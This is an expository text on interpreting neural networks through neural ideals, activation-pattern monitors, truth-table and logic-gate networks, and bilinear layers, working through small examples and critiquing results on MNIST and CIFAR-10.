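Recent work assigns numbers to neural ideals to classify codes. In *Neural Codes via Homological Invariants of Polarized Neural Ideals*, Kara and Lew (2026) first replace each factor (1 − x) in the canonical form with a new variable y. For example, this step, called polarisation, turns h₂(1 − h₁) into h₂y₁. Every relation then becomes a product of variables, and algebraists have a well-developed theory of such products.

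Such products satisfy equations among themselves. For instance, xz and yz satisfy y · xz = x · yz. These equations can themselves be related by further equations, and so on. The projective dimension is the number of levels of equations, and the regularity measures how large the degrees become relative to the level.

Kara and Lew prove that for n ≥ 2 units, the projective dimension is at most 2n − 3. A code with only two opposite codewords, such as 000 and 111, reaches this limit. The projective dimension is 0 exactly when the canonical form has a single relation, as it does for h₁ and h₂. The regularity is at most 2n − 1, with equality exactly when the only missing codewords are two opposite ones. The regularity is 1 exactly when some units never change state and the others take every combination of states.

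Both numbers depend only on which codewords are missing. They can therefore differ between a layer with a few simple constraints and one with a more complicated set, but identifying the pixels or units involved requires the canonical form.

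## Applying neural ideals to a trained digit classifier

In September 2026, Yerrapati and colleagues published a preprint that applies neural ideals to the MNIST classifier described in the first section. They aim to identify the features that each hidden unit captures. However, their algebra produces one ideal for each class of images, such as the digit 3, not one for each unit.

### From biases to a class ideal

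The procedure has four steps:

1. Read each unit's threshold from its bias.
2. Run the training images through the network and record the codeword of each.
3. Collect the codewords of all images in one class. These form the allowed code space of the class, and every other pattern of the same length is forbidden.
4. Write the pseudo-monomial of each forbidden codeword. Together these generate the neural ideal of the class.

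Step 4 is the standard definition of a neural ideal, which Petersen and colleagues also use. Step 3 is new. Yerrapati and colleagues split the code by class, whereas Curto and colleagues built a single code from all the activity of an animal's cells. A class ideal therefore describes the hidden units' states when the input is, say, a 3, but it does not directly describe which images switch a given unit on.

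### The XOR network

The paper's worked example is the two-pixel edge detector from the first section. The pixels are x₁ and x₂, and x₃ and x₄ are the hidden units called h₁ (at least one pixel white) and h₂ (both white) earlier. Class 1 is the set of inputs that turn the output unit on. The codeword lists only the values of x₁ to x₄, because they determine the output.

| Pixels x₁, x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Codeword | Class |
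|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1010 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0110 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1111 | 0 |

Class 1 has two allowed codewords, 1010 and 0110. The other 14 of the 16 possible patterns are forbidden, and each gives a generator with four factors. Yerrapati and colleagues reduce these to four polynomials, each of which must equal 0 for every input in the class:

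- x₄: the "both white" unit is off.
- 1 − x₃: the "at least one white" unit is on.
- x₁x₂: the pixels are not both white.
- 1 − x₁ − x₂: exactly one pixel is white.

The last polynomial started as (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which means that the pixels are not both black. It expands to 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂, and dropping the final term leaves 1 − x₁ − x₂, since x₁x₂ is already in the ideal. The list is in canonical form if it keeps the original product instead of this shortened polynomial. The shortened polynomial also makes x₁x₂ redundant, because multiplying it by x₁ and replacing x₁² with x₁ leaves −x₁x₂. Three polynomials are therefore enough.

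For class 0, the same steps start from the codewords 0000 and 1111. The four values within each codeword are equal, so the canonical form consists of the 12 products xᵢ(1 − xⱼ) with i and j different. Each product means that if xᵢ is 1, so is xⱼ.

These rules are exact for all four inputs, but the rules for class 1 don't explain what the hidden units detect. Unit x₃ is on for both inputs in the class, so the relation 1 − x₃ would be the same if x₃ were on for every possible input. To find out what x₃ detects, we need inputs that leave it off, and those are all in class 0. The canonical form of a single code containing the codewords of both classes includes the three relations given for x₃ in the previous section, which describe it exactly.

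### What the MNIST experiment contains

Yerrapati and colleagues trained their MNIST network, which has hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units, for ten passes through the training images. They explain how images of a digit such as 3 would produce an allowed code, and they give the general formula for the generators. They do not present a canonical form for this network, test a class ideal on images kept out of training, or report how many distinct codewords each digit produced. They acknowledge that larger networks need a lot of computing power.

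The paper does present two kinds of results. The first is a set of averaged images called "feature balance maps". Each map is the difference between the average of all the training images that switch a hidden unit on and the average of all those that leave it off. The paper shows the learned features of three hidden units and balance maps for several digits. An accompanying program displays these maps next to the network's connections.

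The second is a heat map of the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. Units 6 and 8 have positive weights for the digit 0, while units 4 and 5 have negative ones. The digit 3 depends strongly on unit 3, and some of the most negative weights belong to the digit 6. Yerrapati and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single unit decides a digit. They also suggest that the features of units 6 and 8 occur more often in images of 0, but the weights can't show that. A weight determines how much a unit adds to a digit's score when the unit is on, so a unit could have a large positive weight for 0 and be off for every 0 in the dataset.

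Even the sign of an output weight means little by itself. The network labels each image with the highest-scoring digit, so only the differences between a unit's weights for different digits affect the label. For example, adding 5 to all ten weights leaving unit 1 turns a weight of −3 into 2, but it raises all ten scores for any given image by the same amount, so no label changes.

Neither the averages nor the heat map uses the neural ideal. The averages require only a record of when each unit was on, and the heat map requires only the weights.

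The ideals also don't describe the pixels. MNIST pixels are grey, rather than 0 or 1 as in the XOR network, so they can't be part of the codeword, which begins at the first hidden layer. A relation such as x₃x₈ in the ideal for the digit 3 would mean that units 3 and 8 are never both on for the recorded images of a 3, but it would not involve any pixels. For a first-layer unit, the weights give the connection to the pixels as a linear inequality. For a second-layer unit, the connection requires the list of pieces described earlier, because the on/off states of the first layer aren't enough.

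### Codewords that two classes share

According to one of the paper's theorems, an input belongs to a class exactly when every polynomial in that class's ideal is 0 on the input's codeword. The theorem requires that inputs from different classes never share a codeword, a condition that ReLU networks can violate.

For example, a network might have two inputs and two outputs, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and assign class 1 if the first output is larger and class 2 if the second is. The input (2, 1) then belongs to class 1 and (1, 2) to class 2. Both units are on for both inputs, so both inputs have the codeword 11, which is therefore in both allowed codes. Every polynomial in either ideal is 0 on 11, so the theorem would place each input in both classes.

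The polynomials in a class ideal are all 0 on a codeword exactly when that codeword is in the allowed code of the class. The ideal therefore records which codewords the class produced. In a network of step units, like the XOR network, the codeword determines the class the network assigns, because the outputs receive only the 0s and 1s of the last hidden layer. In a ReLU network, the outputs also receive magnitudes, which the codeword leaves out, so the codeword may not determine the class. Even in a step network, the codeword may not determine the true label, since a badly written 3 may get the same codeword as an 8.

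The missing magnitudes matter for describing hidden units too. Pixels of 0.9 and 0.2 switch on the ReLU version of the two-pixel edge unit, as we saw earlier, but pixels of 0.6 and 0.4 leave it off, with a pre-activation of −0.3. In both cases, the first earlier unit is on and the second is off. If a and b stand for the earlier units and e for the edge unit, the codewords that occur are 000, 100, 101, 010 and 011, and the canonical form is:

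- ab: the earlier units are never both on.
- (1 − a)(1 − b)e: the edge unit is on only if at least one earlier unit is.

Both relations are true, but neither guarantees that the edge unit is on. No formula in a and b can, because the same values of a and b occur with the edge unit on and with it off. Splitting the code into classes or collecting more images would not change this.

The on/off states are often enough for recognising digits, however. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, recorded the codewords of trained networks and gave them to simple classifiers. One of these, K-nearest neighbours, labels a codeword using the most similar codewords in the training set. It reached between 98.59% and 99.49% accuracy with codewords from five convolutional networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 photographs, codewords from networks with five fully connected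 hidden layers gave about 50%, similar to the accuracy on the raw images. These classifiers rely on how close codewords are, but an ideal records only whether a codeword is allowed, so it does not distinguish a forbidden codeword that differs from a thousand allowed ones in a single unit from one that resembles none of them.

### Codewords that have not appeared yet

MNIST has 60,000 training images, about 6,000 for each digit, and sixteen units have 65,536 possible codewords. Even if every image of a 3 gave a different codeword, over 90% of the codewords would be forbidden for that digit, whatever the network's weights. Some of these may be impossible for any image, and others may be produced by a 3 that is not in the training set. The ideal does not distinguish between the two. If the codeword covers both hidden layers, there are 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) possible codewords, and practically all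 of them are forbidden.

Leaving out a single input can change these descriptions a great deal. Without (1, 1), as we saw earlier, the description of the two-pixel unit changes from "the pixels differ" to "either pixel is white". The ideals change too, because the XOR network then produces only the codewords 0000, 1010 and 0110. Unit x₄ is off in all three, so the ideal of the whole code now contains x₄ by itself, which wrongly implies that the unit can never switch on. Class 0 has only the codeword 0000 left, so its rule changes from "all four values agree" to "all four values are 0".

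Yerrapati and colleagues address sampling with a stabilisation theorem, under which any large enough sample of a class gives its true ideal. The number of codewords is finite, so the ideal stops changing once all of them have appeared. But if one codeword comes from a single image among the 6,000, a sample of 5,999 images can miss it and give the wrong ideal. In that case, only a sample of all 6,000 is guaranteed to give the true ideal.

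A random sample can still miss rare codewords. A random half of the images has a one in two chance of including any particular image. If ten codewords each come from a single image, the chance that a random half, 3,000 images, includes all ten is roughly one in a thousand.

Codewords that occur only once are probably common in wide layers. He et al. trained networks with one hidden layer of 3 to 100 units on MNIST and calculated a "redundancy ratio", the number of images minus the number of distinct codewords, divided by the number of images. The ratio was close to 1 for the narrowest layers, where three units can produce only eight codewords for 60,000 images. It fell to almost 0 as the layers grew wider, so nearly every image had a unique codeword.

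The conditions of the paper's two theorems are therefore hard to satisfy together. In a layer of three units, the code is complete after a few images, but ten digits have to share eight codewords. In a wide layer, training images from different classes rarely share a codeword, but nearly every new image adds a new codeword, so the ideal keeps changing until the images run out. A second layer of 16 units may fall in between. He and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 40 units on CIFAR-10 and found that codewords from the first layer almost never repeated, while those from later layers repeated more often.

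Adding images to a sample can add codewords to the code but never remove any, so the ideal can only shrink or stay the same. The ideal of a sample of any size therefore contains every relation that is true of the whole class. A relation that fails on one image is false for the class, however many images are added later. For example, if units 3 and 8 are both on for one image of the digit 3, this rules out the relation x₃x₈.

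### How often new images break the relations

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, had already tested much the same idea on held-out data, without the algebra. They wanted a driving system to give a warning when its network receives an input unlike its training data. For each class, they stored the on/off patterns that a late layer produced on the training images the network classified correctly. For each new image, the monitor checks whether the layer's pattern is in the stored set for the label the network chose.

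The MNIST network was 98.81% accurate on validation images, and the monitor covered a layer of 40 units. For 7.66% of the validation images, the layer's pattern was outside the stored set, which means that the image broke at least one relation in the ideal of its class. The network misclassified only 10.70% of these images, so most images that broke a relation were digits it had labelled correctly.

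They then added to the stored sets every pattern that differs from a stored one in one unit, and then those that differ in two. For the pattern 001, changing one unit at a time gives –01, 0–1 and 00–, where a dash stands for either value. Adding codewords shrinks the ideal. The last column below follows from the other figures and the network's error rate of 1.19%.

| Units that may differ | Images outside the set | Of these, misclassified | Share of all errors that fall outside |
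|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | about 16% |

The exact set of training patterns catches most of the network's mistakes but raises many false alarms. Enlarging the set reduces the false alarms, but it then misses most of the mistakes. The exact set did worse on German traffic signs, where Cheng and colleagues monitored 21 of the 84 units in a layer, for stop signs only. 32.92% of the images produced patterns absent from training, although the network misclassified only 3.27%.

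These networks differ from that of Yerrapati and colleagues, so the percentages don't apply to it. But a similar check would be easy to run on their network, and a rough estimate doesn't require new images. If the images are a random sample, the share whose codeword occurs only once approximates the chance that the next image will have a new codeword (the Good–Turing estimate).

Cheng and colleagues stored their patterns in decision diagrams. Checking a new pattern against a diagram takes at most one test per unit, and they consider diagrams practical for up to about 200 units. A diagram contains the same information as the class ideal, since each determines the set of allowed codewords. The diagrams handled 40 units, while Petersen and colleagues timed the canonical form on up to ten. The advantage of the canonical form is that it lists short relations a person can read.

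A probability model of the images can help distinguish rare codewords from impossible ones. In *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, Chaudhari and Moura (2025) calculate the probability of each on/off pattern when the inputs follow a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Once the pattern is fixed, every pre-activation is a linear function of the pixels, and linear functions of Gaussian variables are also Gaussian. The probability of the pattern is then the probability that all the pre-activations have the required signs.

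For example, let two pixel values x₁ and x₂ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two units have pre-activations x₁ and x₁ + x₂. The units' boundaries meet at 45 degrees in the plane of pixel values. Both units are on in a wedge of 135 degrees, so the codeword 11 has probability 135/360 = 3/8. The codeword 00 has the same probability, and 10 and 01 have probability 1/8 each.

A rare codeword with a probability of 1 in 6,000 is missing from about 37% of random samples of 6,000 images. Under the model, such a codeword has a small probability, while an impossible one has a probability of 0. But the model only approximates real handwriting, so it could give a noticeable probability to codewords that no digit produces.

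### What an average image can miss

The MNIST algebra doesn't describe units in terms of pixels, so the averaged images are the only part of the experiment that shows what a unit responds to. The paper's XOR network shows how much information such a statistical summary can leave out. The table gives the averages for that network's three units, taken over all four inputs, with the left pixel first.

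| Unit | Average when on | Average when off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃: at least one pixel white | (0.67, 0.67) | (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| x₄: both pixels white | (1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Output: exactly one pixel white | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

The output unit's two averages are identical, as the first section noted, so its balance map is blank. The maps for x₃ and x₄ are the same, although the units compute different functions. No one could recover any of the rules from the three maps alone.

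Neuroscientists have long used a similar method, in which they show an animal random patterns and average the ones that come just before a cell fires. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) applies this method to artificial networks, including MNIST classifiers. It notes that the average is an unbiased estimate of the cell's receptive field only if the distribution of patterns is spherically symmetric, meaning that it looks the same in every direction, as Gaussian noise does. The distribution of handwritten digits is not spherically symmetric, because a white pixel in a stroke usually has white neighbours.

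Such correlations can make pixels that the unit ignores look important. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels are each white half of the time and have the same colour in 90% of images. A unit gives the right pixel a weight of 0 and is on only when the left pixel is white. The average image is (1, 0.9) when the unit is on and (0, 0.1) when it is off. The difference is (1, 0.8), so the right pixel looks almost as important as the left.

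A correction called whitening removes the effect of correlations between pixels. According to *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, it is equivalent to fitting the response by linear least squares. In the example, the fit correctly gives the left pixel a weight of 1 and the right pixel a weight of 0. Whitening doesn't help with the XOR output unit, because the best linear fit gives both pixels a weight of 0 if the four inputs are equally common.

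A second method from neuroscience compares covariances, which measure how pixels vary together. It detects the XOR rule because the two pixels always have opposite colours when the output unit is on, giving a covariance of −0.25, and always match when it is off, giving a covariance of 0.25. But both methods fail for a unit with three input pixels that is on when an odd number of them are white. Each pixel is white in half of the "on" inputs and half of the "off" inputs, and every pair of pixels has a covariance of 0 in both groups. The neural ideal of the three pixels and the unit captures the rule. Eight of the 16 possible codewords are missing, and the canonical form lists all eight because no two of them can merge.

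## Networks built so that each unit has a short formula

Training an ordinary classifier produces some units whose formulas have millions of terms. The alternative is to choose, before training, an architecture in which every unit has a short formula. One way is to give each unit very few inputs, which usually lowers accuracy or requires a much larger network. Another is to replace the non-linear step with a multiplication, so that each unit computes a simple polynomial.

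### Truth-table networks

A unit with few input bits has a small truth table, however complicated its internal calculation. If its inputs total six bits, for example, a table with 64 rows describes it completely. *LogicNets* (2020) uses this fact to design networks for FPGAs, programmable chips that consist of small truth tables.

Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi (2022), in *Truth-Table Net*, applied the idea to convolutional filters. Each filter in their network, TTnet, has at most nine binary inputs, so its truth table has at most 2⁹ = 512 rows. The weights can be any real numbers.

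Their example is a filter over a 2 by 2 block of pixels. The weights are 10 for the top left pixel (x₀), −1 for the top right (x₁), 3 for the bottom left (x₂) and −5 for the bottom right (x₃), and there is no bias. If x₀ is white, the sum is at least 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so the unit is on. That leaves the eight rows in which x₀ is black:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Weighted sum | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
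| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −6 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | off |

The paper prints different sums for the last three rows, but with the same signs. Quine–McCluskey merging reduces the ten "on" rows to "x₀, or x₂ and not x₃". The unit is on when the top left pixel is white, or when the bottom left is white and the bottom right is black. The formula omits the top right pixel because its weight is too small to change the result in any row.

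This formula depends on counting a sum of exactly 0 as off, as Benamira and colleagues do. If 0 counted as on, four black pixels would also switch the unit on. The formula would then need a third term, "not x₁ and not x₃", and the top right pixel would matter.

Since only the number of inputs affects the size of the table, a filter can also contain a layer of its own. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, work through a filter of this kind with four inputs in a row, x₀ to x₃. Inside it, four ReLU units each look at three neighbouring inputs, first x₀, x₁ and x₂, then x₁, x₂ and x₃. The output adds up the eight results, multiplied by these weights:

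| Inner unit | Weights for its three inputs | Output weight, first position | Output weight, second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, −1, 3 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 6, −5, 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 4, −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 3 | −5 | 0 |

For the input 0001, the first position contains only zeros and contributes nothing. The second contains 0, 0 and 1, so the inner units have pre-activations of 3, 4, −3 and 3, and the ReLU turns the −3 into 0. The output is −5 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 1, so the filter is on. The output is 0 for 0000, which counts as off, and −9 or lower for the other 14 inputs. The 20 weights therefore reduce to "x₃ and not x₀ and not x₁ and not x₂".

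The inner layer makes it possible to compute functions that no single step unit can, such as the two-pixel edge detector. The worst-case formula is also longer. A step unit with nine inputs has at most 126 prime implicants, but an arbitrary function of nine inputs may need 256 "and" terms, as does the function that is on when an odd number of inputs are white.

Keeping the number of inputs this low is harder in the later layers of a convolutional network, which usually have many channels. A 2 by 2 filter over 32 channels would have 128 inputs, so Benamira and colleagues divide the channels into 16 groups and connect each filter to only one group, which leaves eight inputs. Training also needs an adjustment, because the usual method, gradient descent, changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. A step function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show which direction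 that is. TTnets therefore use the "straight-through estimator", which calculates the changes as if the step function passed its input on unaltered.

### What short truth tables cost

A later conference paper, *Truth Table Net* by Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, raises the limit to 16 inputs per filter and measures the size of the resulting formulas in logic gates.

| Dataset | Inputs per filter | Real-valued first layer | Accuracy | Logic gates |
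|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | no | 97.44% | 34,000 |
| MNIST | 6 | no | 98.32% | 188,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | no | 50.10% | 565,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | no | 70.75% | 189 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | yes | 84.63% | 1.2 billion |
| ImageNet | 16 | yes | 41.6% | not given |

The MNIST counts leave out the final layer, which combines the hidden units' outputs and would add 360,000 gates to the smaller network and 2.9 million to the larger. The hidden units therefore make up only a small part of the full circuit for digits. Photographs are much harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, the network with twelve inputs per filter was 20 percentage points more accurate than the one with six, but used over 300 times as many gates. According to the same paper, binarised networks now reach 70% to 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs.

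The researchers also varied the number of inputs on CIFAR-10 while keeping a real-valued first layer. Accuracy rose from 77.5% with four inputs to 84.3% with twelve and 89.1% with 24. Even four inputs seem to give respectable accuracy, and 24 come close to the 89.5% to 91.6% of the ordinary networks that Wan and Choe examined. But the formulas are less simple than their length suggests, because the first layer is an ordinary convolution with real-valued weights. The 0s and 1s that enter the truth tables therefore already depend on weighted sums of many colour values, and a formula with four such variables is short only for someone who knows what each variable stands for. Without that layer, and with six inputs per filter, accuracy was only 50.10%.

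TTnet was designed mainly so that properties of its behaviour could be proved. One MNIST version, with nine inputs per filter, classified 98.33% of test images correctly. For 95.12% of the test images, it was also proved that no change of up to 0.1 in each pixel's brightness would alter the correct answer, and the proof took an average of 0.012 seconds per image. The corresponding percentages for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, were 49.23% and 32.32%.

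A complete truth table also lets researchers edit a unit after training. The original paper describes removing rules that appeared to come from overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training images. Under larger changes to the pixels, this raised the share of images with a proof by 0.43 points on MNIST and 0.29 on CIFAR-10, without reducing ordinary accuracy. Benamira and colleagues also mark impossible input combinations, such as a pixel brighter than 0.7 but not brighter than 0.5, as "don't-cares", which lets Quine–McCluskey merging find a shorter formula.

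### Logic-gate networks

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of inputs per unit to two. Each unit is a single logic gate, such as "and", "or" or "exclusive or". Two binary inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, including trivial ones that copy an input or always output 0. The two-pixel edge detector, which takes three step units in an ordinary network, takes one gate here.

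Choosing one gate out of 16 is a discrete decision, and gradient descent works only with quantities that can change gradually. During training, each unit is therefore a mixture of all 16 gates. It has a score wᵢ for each gate, and the share of gate i in the mixture is

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(w₁) + … + exp(w₁₆))

The unit outputs the weighted average of the gates' outputs. These averages lie between 0 and 1, so each gate needs a version that accepts such values. "And" becomes xy, and "exclusive or" becomes x + y − 2xy, the same polynomial as in the section on pixel combinations.

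A small calculation shows how the scores come to favour the right gate. Suppose a unit should learn XOR and all 16 scores start equal. For any input, eight gates output 1 and eight output 0, so the mixture outputs 0.5. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is pᵢ times the difference between gate i's output and the mixture's output, which is 1/32 or −1/32 here. Each input therefore raises the score of every gate that gives the right answer and lowers the others by the same amount. After one pass through the four inputs, with the changes added together, the scores have moved as follows:

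| Gate | Outputs for 00, 10, 01, 11 | Correct answers | Change in score (in equal steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Or | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | +2 |
| And | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Equal | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −4 |

In a real network, a hidden unit has no target output of its own. Gradient descent works backwards from the error in the predicted label to calculate whether the unit's output should have been higher or lower.

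When training ends, each unit keeps only its highest-scoring gate, which can change what the network computes. For example, a mixture of 60% "exclusive or" and 40% "or" outputs 0.4 for two white pixels, but the "exclusive or" gate that is kept outputs 0. Such differences can add up over many layers, so the formulas are exact only for the final network.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, reduce this problem by fixing the gates one layer at a time, starting with the first, so that later layers can adapt. They also let each unit learn which inputs to use, whereas earlier networks used random, fixed connections. Each of the 16 candidates in a unit's mixture has its own gate and its own pair of inputs. Training replaces the other 15 with new random ones if one candidate's share reaches 95%, and replaces all 16 if no candidate gets above 40%. By the end, a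 single candidate dominates in most units, often in over 90% of them.

Grey and colour images must first be converted to 0s and 1s. Wang and colleagues use a "thermometer" code, which compares each value with a series of thresholds. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0. A first-layer XOR gate might then output 1 when exactly one of two particular pixels has a red value of at least 0.5.

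A convolutional filter can be a single gate or several. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), each filter is a tree of gates. A tree with two levels takes four inputs, feeds them into two gates, and combines the results in a third. Wang and colleagues use single gates and compare their networks with the earlier designs:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Gates left after pruning |
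|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | trees | 99.33% | 6.20 million |
| MNIST | Wang and colleagues, small | 99.31% | 130,000 |
| MNIST | Wang and colleagues, medium | 99.38% | 251,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | random connections, no convolution | 62.57% | 780,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | trees | 71.37% | 3.66 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues, large | 72.56% | 1.08 million |

The comparison leaves out the largest tree networks because they include layers that use ordinary arithmetic, so it doesn't show which logic-gate network is the most accurate on CIFAR-10. Using very short formulas now seems to barely lower accuracy on digits, but it still lowers accuracy a lot on small photographs, even with a million gates.

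Pruning removes gates that never affect the output and gates that only copy or reverse one input. It cut the medium MNIST network from 520,000 gates to 251,000, so about half of the original units had an exact formula that was trivial or irrelevant to the label.

Wang and colleagues also found that filters work better on CIFAR-10 when each takes input from only one channel. In one comparison, accuracy was 69.46% with one channel and 64.90% with all of them. They suspect the thermometer code is the cause, because many of the coded channels lose colour information and keep only parts of edges. If so, part of the gap between logic-gate networks and ordinary ones may come from how the pixels are encoded rather than from the gates.

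Adding more gates does not reliably close the gap. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, widened tree-based networks on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy levelled off. To see why, they compared the gates at matching places in every pair of trees and counted the inputs for which the gates' outputs differ. The average difference fell from 3.05 with 128 filters in the first layer to 1.86 with 512. They conclude that many of the extra filters are redundant. But the measure doesn't account for which inputs each tree receives, so two trees with identical gates count as identical even if they receive different pixels.

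To address this, Park and colleagues divide the first-level gates into groups and use a small logic circuit, the router, to select one group for each image. In a network with 576 first-layer filters, this raised accuracy from 98.55% to 99.10% on MNIST and from 68.56% to 70.28% on CIFAR-10. A much smaller version reached 98.25% on MNIST with 11,000 operations, while a TTnet reached 98.02% with 360,000. They acknowledge that logic-gate networks are still less accurate than mature architectures.

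The short formulas do make the whole network easy to encode for automated reasoning software, which *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses to check robustness and fairness. Each gate's neural ideal needs only a few relations. An "and" gate c with inputs a and b has the canonical form ab(1 − c), (1 − a)c and (1 − b)c. An "exclusive or" gate has four relations, like the edge unit described earlier, and no two-input gate has more. A million gates therefore need at most four million relations, each with at most three factors.

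### Bilinear layers

A bilinear unit has no step or ReLU. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

z = (w·x)(v·x)

Here w and v are two lists of weights, and w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If the inputs are pixels, z is a quadratic polynomial in their brightness. A ReLU unit in a deep layer needs a separate linear formula for each piece of the input space, but the same polynomial holds for every image.

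If the unit counts as on when z > 0, it is on exactly when w·x and v·x are both positive or both negative. This condition doesn't identify which patterns of pixels make the unit's output large, but we can write the polynomial as a symmetric matrix to find them.

Multiplying out the two sums gives a term wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair of pixels i and j. The pair also appears in the opposite order, as wⱼvᵢxⱼxᵢ, so we can share the total equally between the two positions. The result is a symmetric matrix Q with entries

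Qᵢⱼ = (wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ)/2

and z = xᵀQx. An eigenvector of Q is a pattern of pixel values that Q only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Any pattern at right angles to both w and v has an eigenvalue of 0, because Q turns it into zero. At most two eigenvalues remain, and two facts determine them:

- Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, which is w·v.
- The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of Q, which is ((w·v)² + |w|²|v|²)/2, where |w| is the length of w.

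Solving these two equations gives

λ = (w·v ± |w||v|)/2

Since w·v is never larger in size than |w||v|, one eigenvalue is at least zero and the other at most zero. If we rescale w and v to length 1, the eigenvectors are their sum and their difference. With e₊ and e₋ for these patterns, also rescaled to length 1, the unit computes

z = λ₊(e₊·x)² + λ₋(e₋·x)²

The first pattern raises the output and the second lowers it. Because of the squares, a pattern and its reverse have the same effect.

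Now let both lists of weights be (1, −1). Then w·v = 2 and |w||v| = 2, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The only pattern that matters is (1, −1)/√2, and the unit computes

2 × ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = (x₁ − x₂)²

This is the two-pixel edge detector again. Its output is positive whenever the two pixels differ, regardless of which is brighter, and equals their XOR when each pixel is either black or white. One bilinear unit does what would otherwise take two ReLU units in the first layer and one unit in the second.

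With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the unit computes x₁x₂, so for black-or-white pixels it is on when both are white. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the decomposition is

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

The unit responds to overall brightness and subtracts any difference between the pixels. When one pixel is white and the other is black, the two parts cancel exactly.

The same method applies to an output unit that computes a weighted sum of many bilinear units. Its matrix is the same weighted sum of their matrices. For a 784-pixel image, the matrix can have up to 784 eigenvectors, and we can display each one as a picture. These pictures describe the unit exactly only if they include every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. If we leave out eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most ε in absolute value, the score for an image x changes by at most ε|x|².

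This bound can still guarantee that the shortened description gives the same label. For an image with 100 white pixels and the rest black, |x|² is 100. If ε is 0.01, no digit's score changes by more than 1, so the label stays the same whenever the winning digit leads by more than 2.

### Deeper units in terms of pixels

Each of these short formulas describes a unit in terms of its immediate inputs. For a unit in a later layer, the formula in terms of pixels can still be enormous.

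In a TTnet with 3 by 3 filters and a single channel, each second-layer unit has nine inputs and a table of 512 rows. Those inputs depend on a 5 by 5 patch of pixels, so a table written in terms of pixels has 2²⁵ rows, or about 34 million. A third-layer unit depends on a 7 by 7 patch, so its pixel table has 2⁴⁹ rows, or about 563 trillion.

The number of pixels a unit depends on grows more slowly with depth in a logic-gate network. Without pooling, a gate in layer 6 depends on at most 2⁶ = 64 input bits, and a nested formula for it has at most 63 gates. Whether a person can use that formula depends on the types of gate in it. If all 63 are "exclusive or", the unit is on when an odd number of the 64 bits are 1, which is easy to state. But the list of prime implicants then has 2⁶³ entries, about nine billion billion, because every input that switches the unit on needs its own entry.

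The degree of a bilinear unit's polynomial doubles with each layer. A first-layer unit with 784 input pixels has only 1,568 weights, in two lists, but multiplying out its formula gives up to 307,720 different product terms. A second-layer unit has degree 4 and up to 15.9 billion terms. A single symmetric matrix over the pixels can no longer represent it, so eigenvectors describe it only in terms of first-layer outputs.

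Questions about deep units can still be hard to answer when every unit has a short local formula. Logic gates can form any Boolean circuit, so deciding whether some image switches on a given deep gate is NP-complete. Goyal and Dutta found the same for binarised networks.

Routing can make even a shallow unit depend on the whole image. With two groups in Park and colleagues' design, a unit's local formula is "group 1 is selected and gate A is on, or group 2 is selected and gate B is on". Gates A and B may each read only two bits, but the router combines evidence from every position in the image before it selects a group. An exact description of the unit in terms of pixels therefore has to include the router's formula.

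## Replacing pixels with named visual features

Even an exact formula over pixels may not show what a unit detects. Suppose a deep unit in a scene classifier is on for images of water. Water can be blue, green or brown, and can fill the picture or occupy one corner, so no short combination of pixel values covers every case. A formula over earlier units may be shorter, but the reader would then need to know what those units detect. Researchers who want a description in words therefore use named features as the variables, in formulas such as "water and not blue".

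Named features add a source of error, because someone must decide which parts of a photograph count as water, for example. Researchers then search for the formula that best matches the unit, and even the best match is usually far from perfect.
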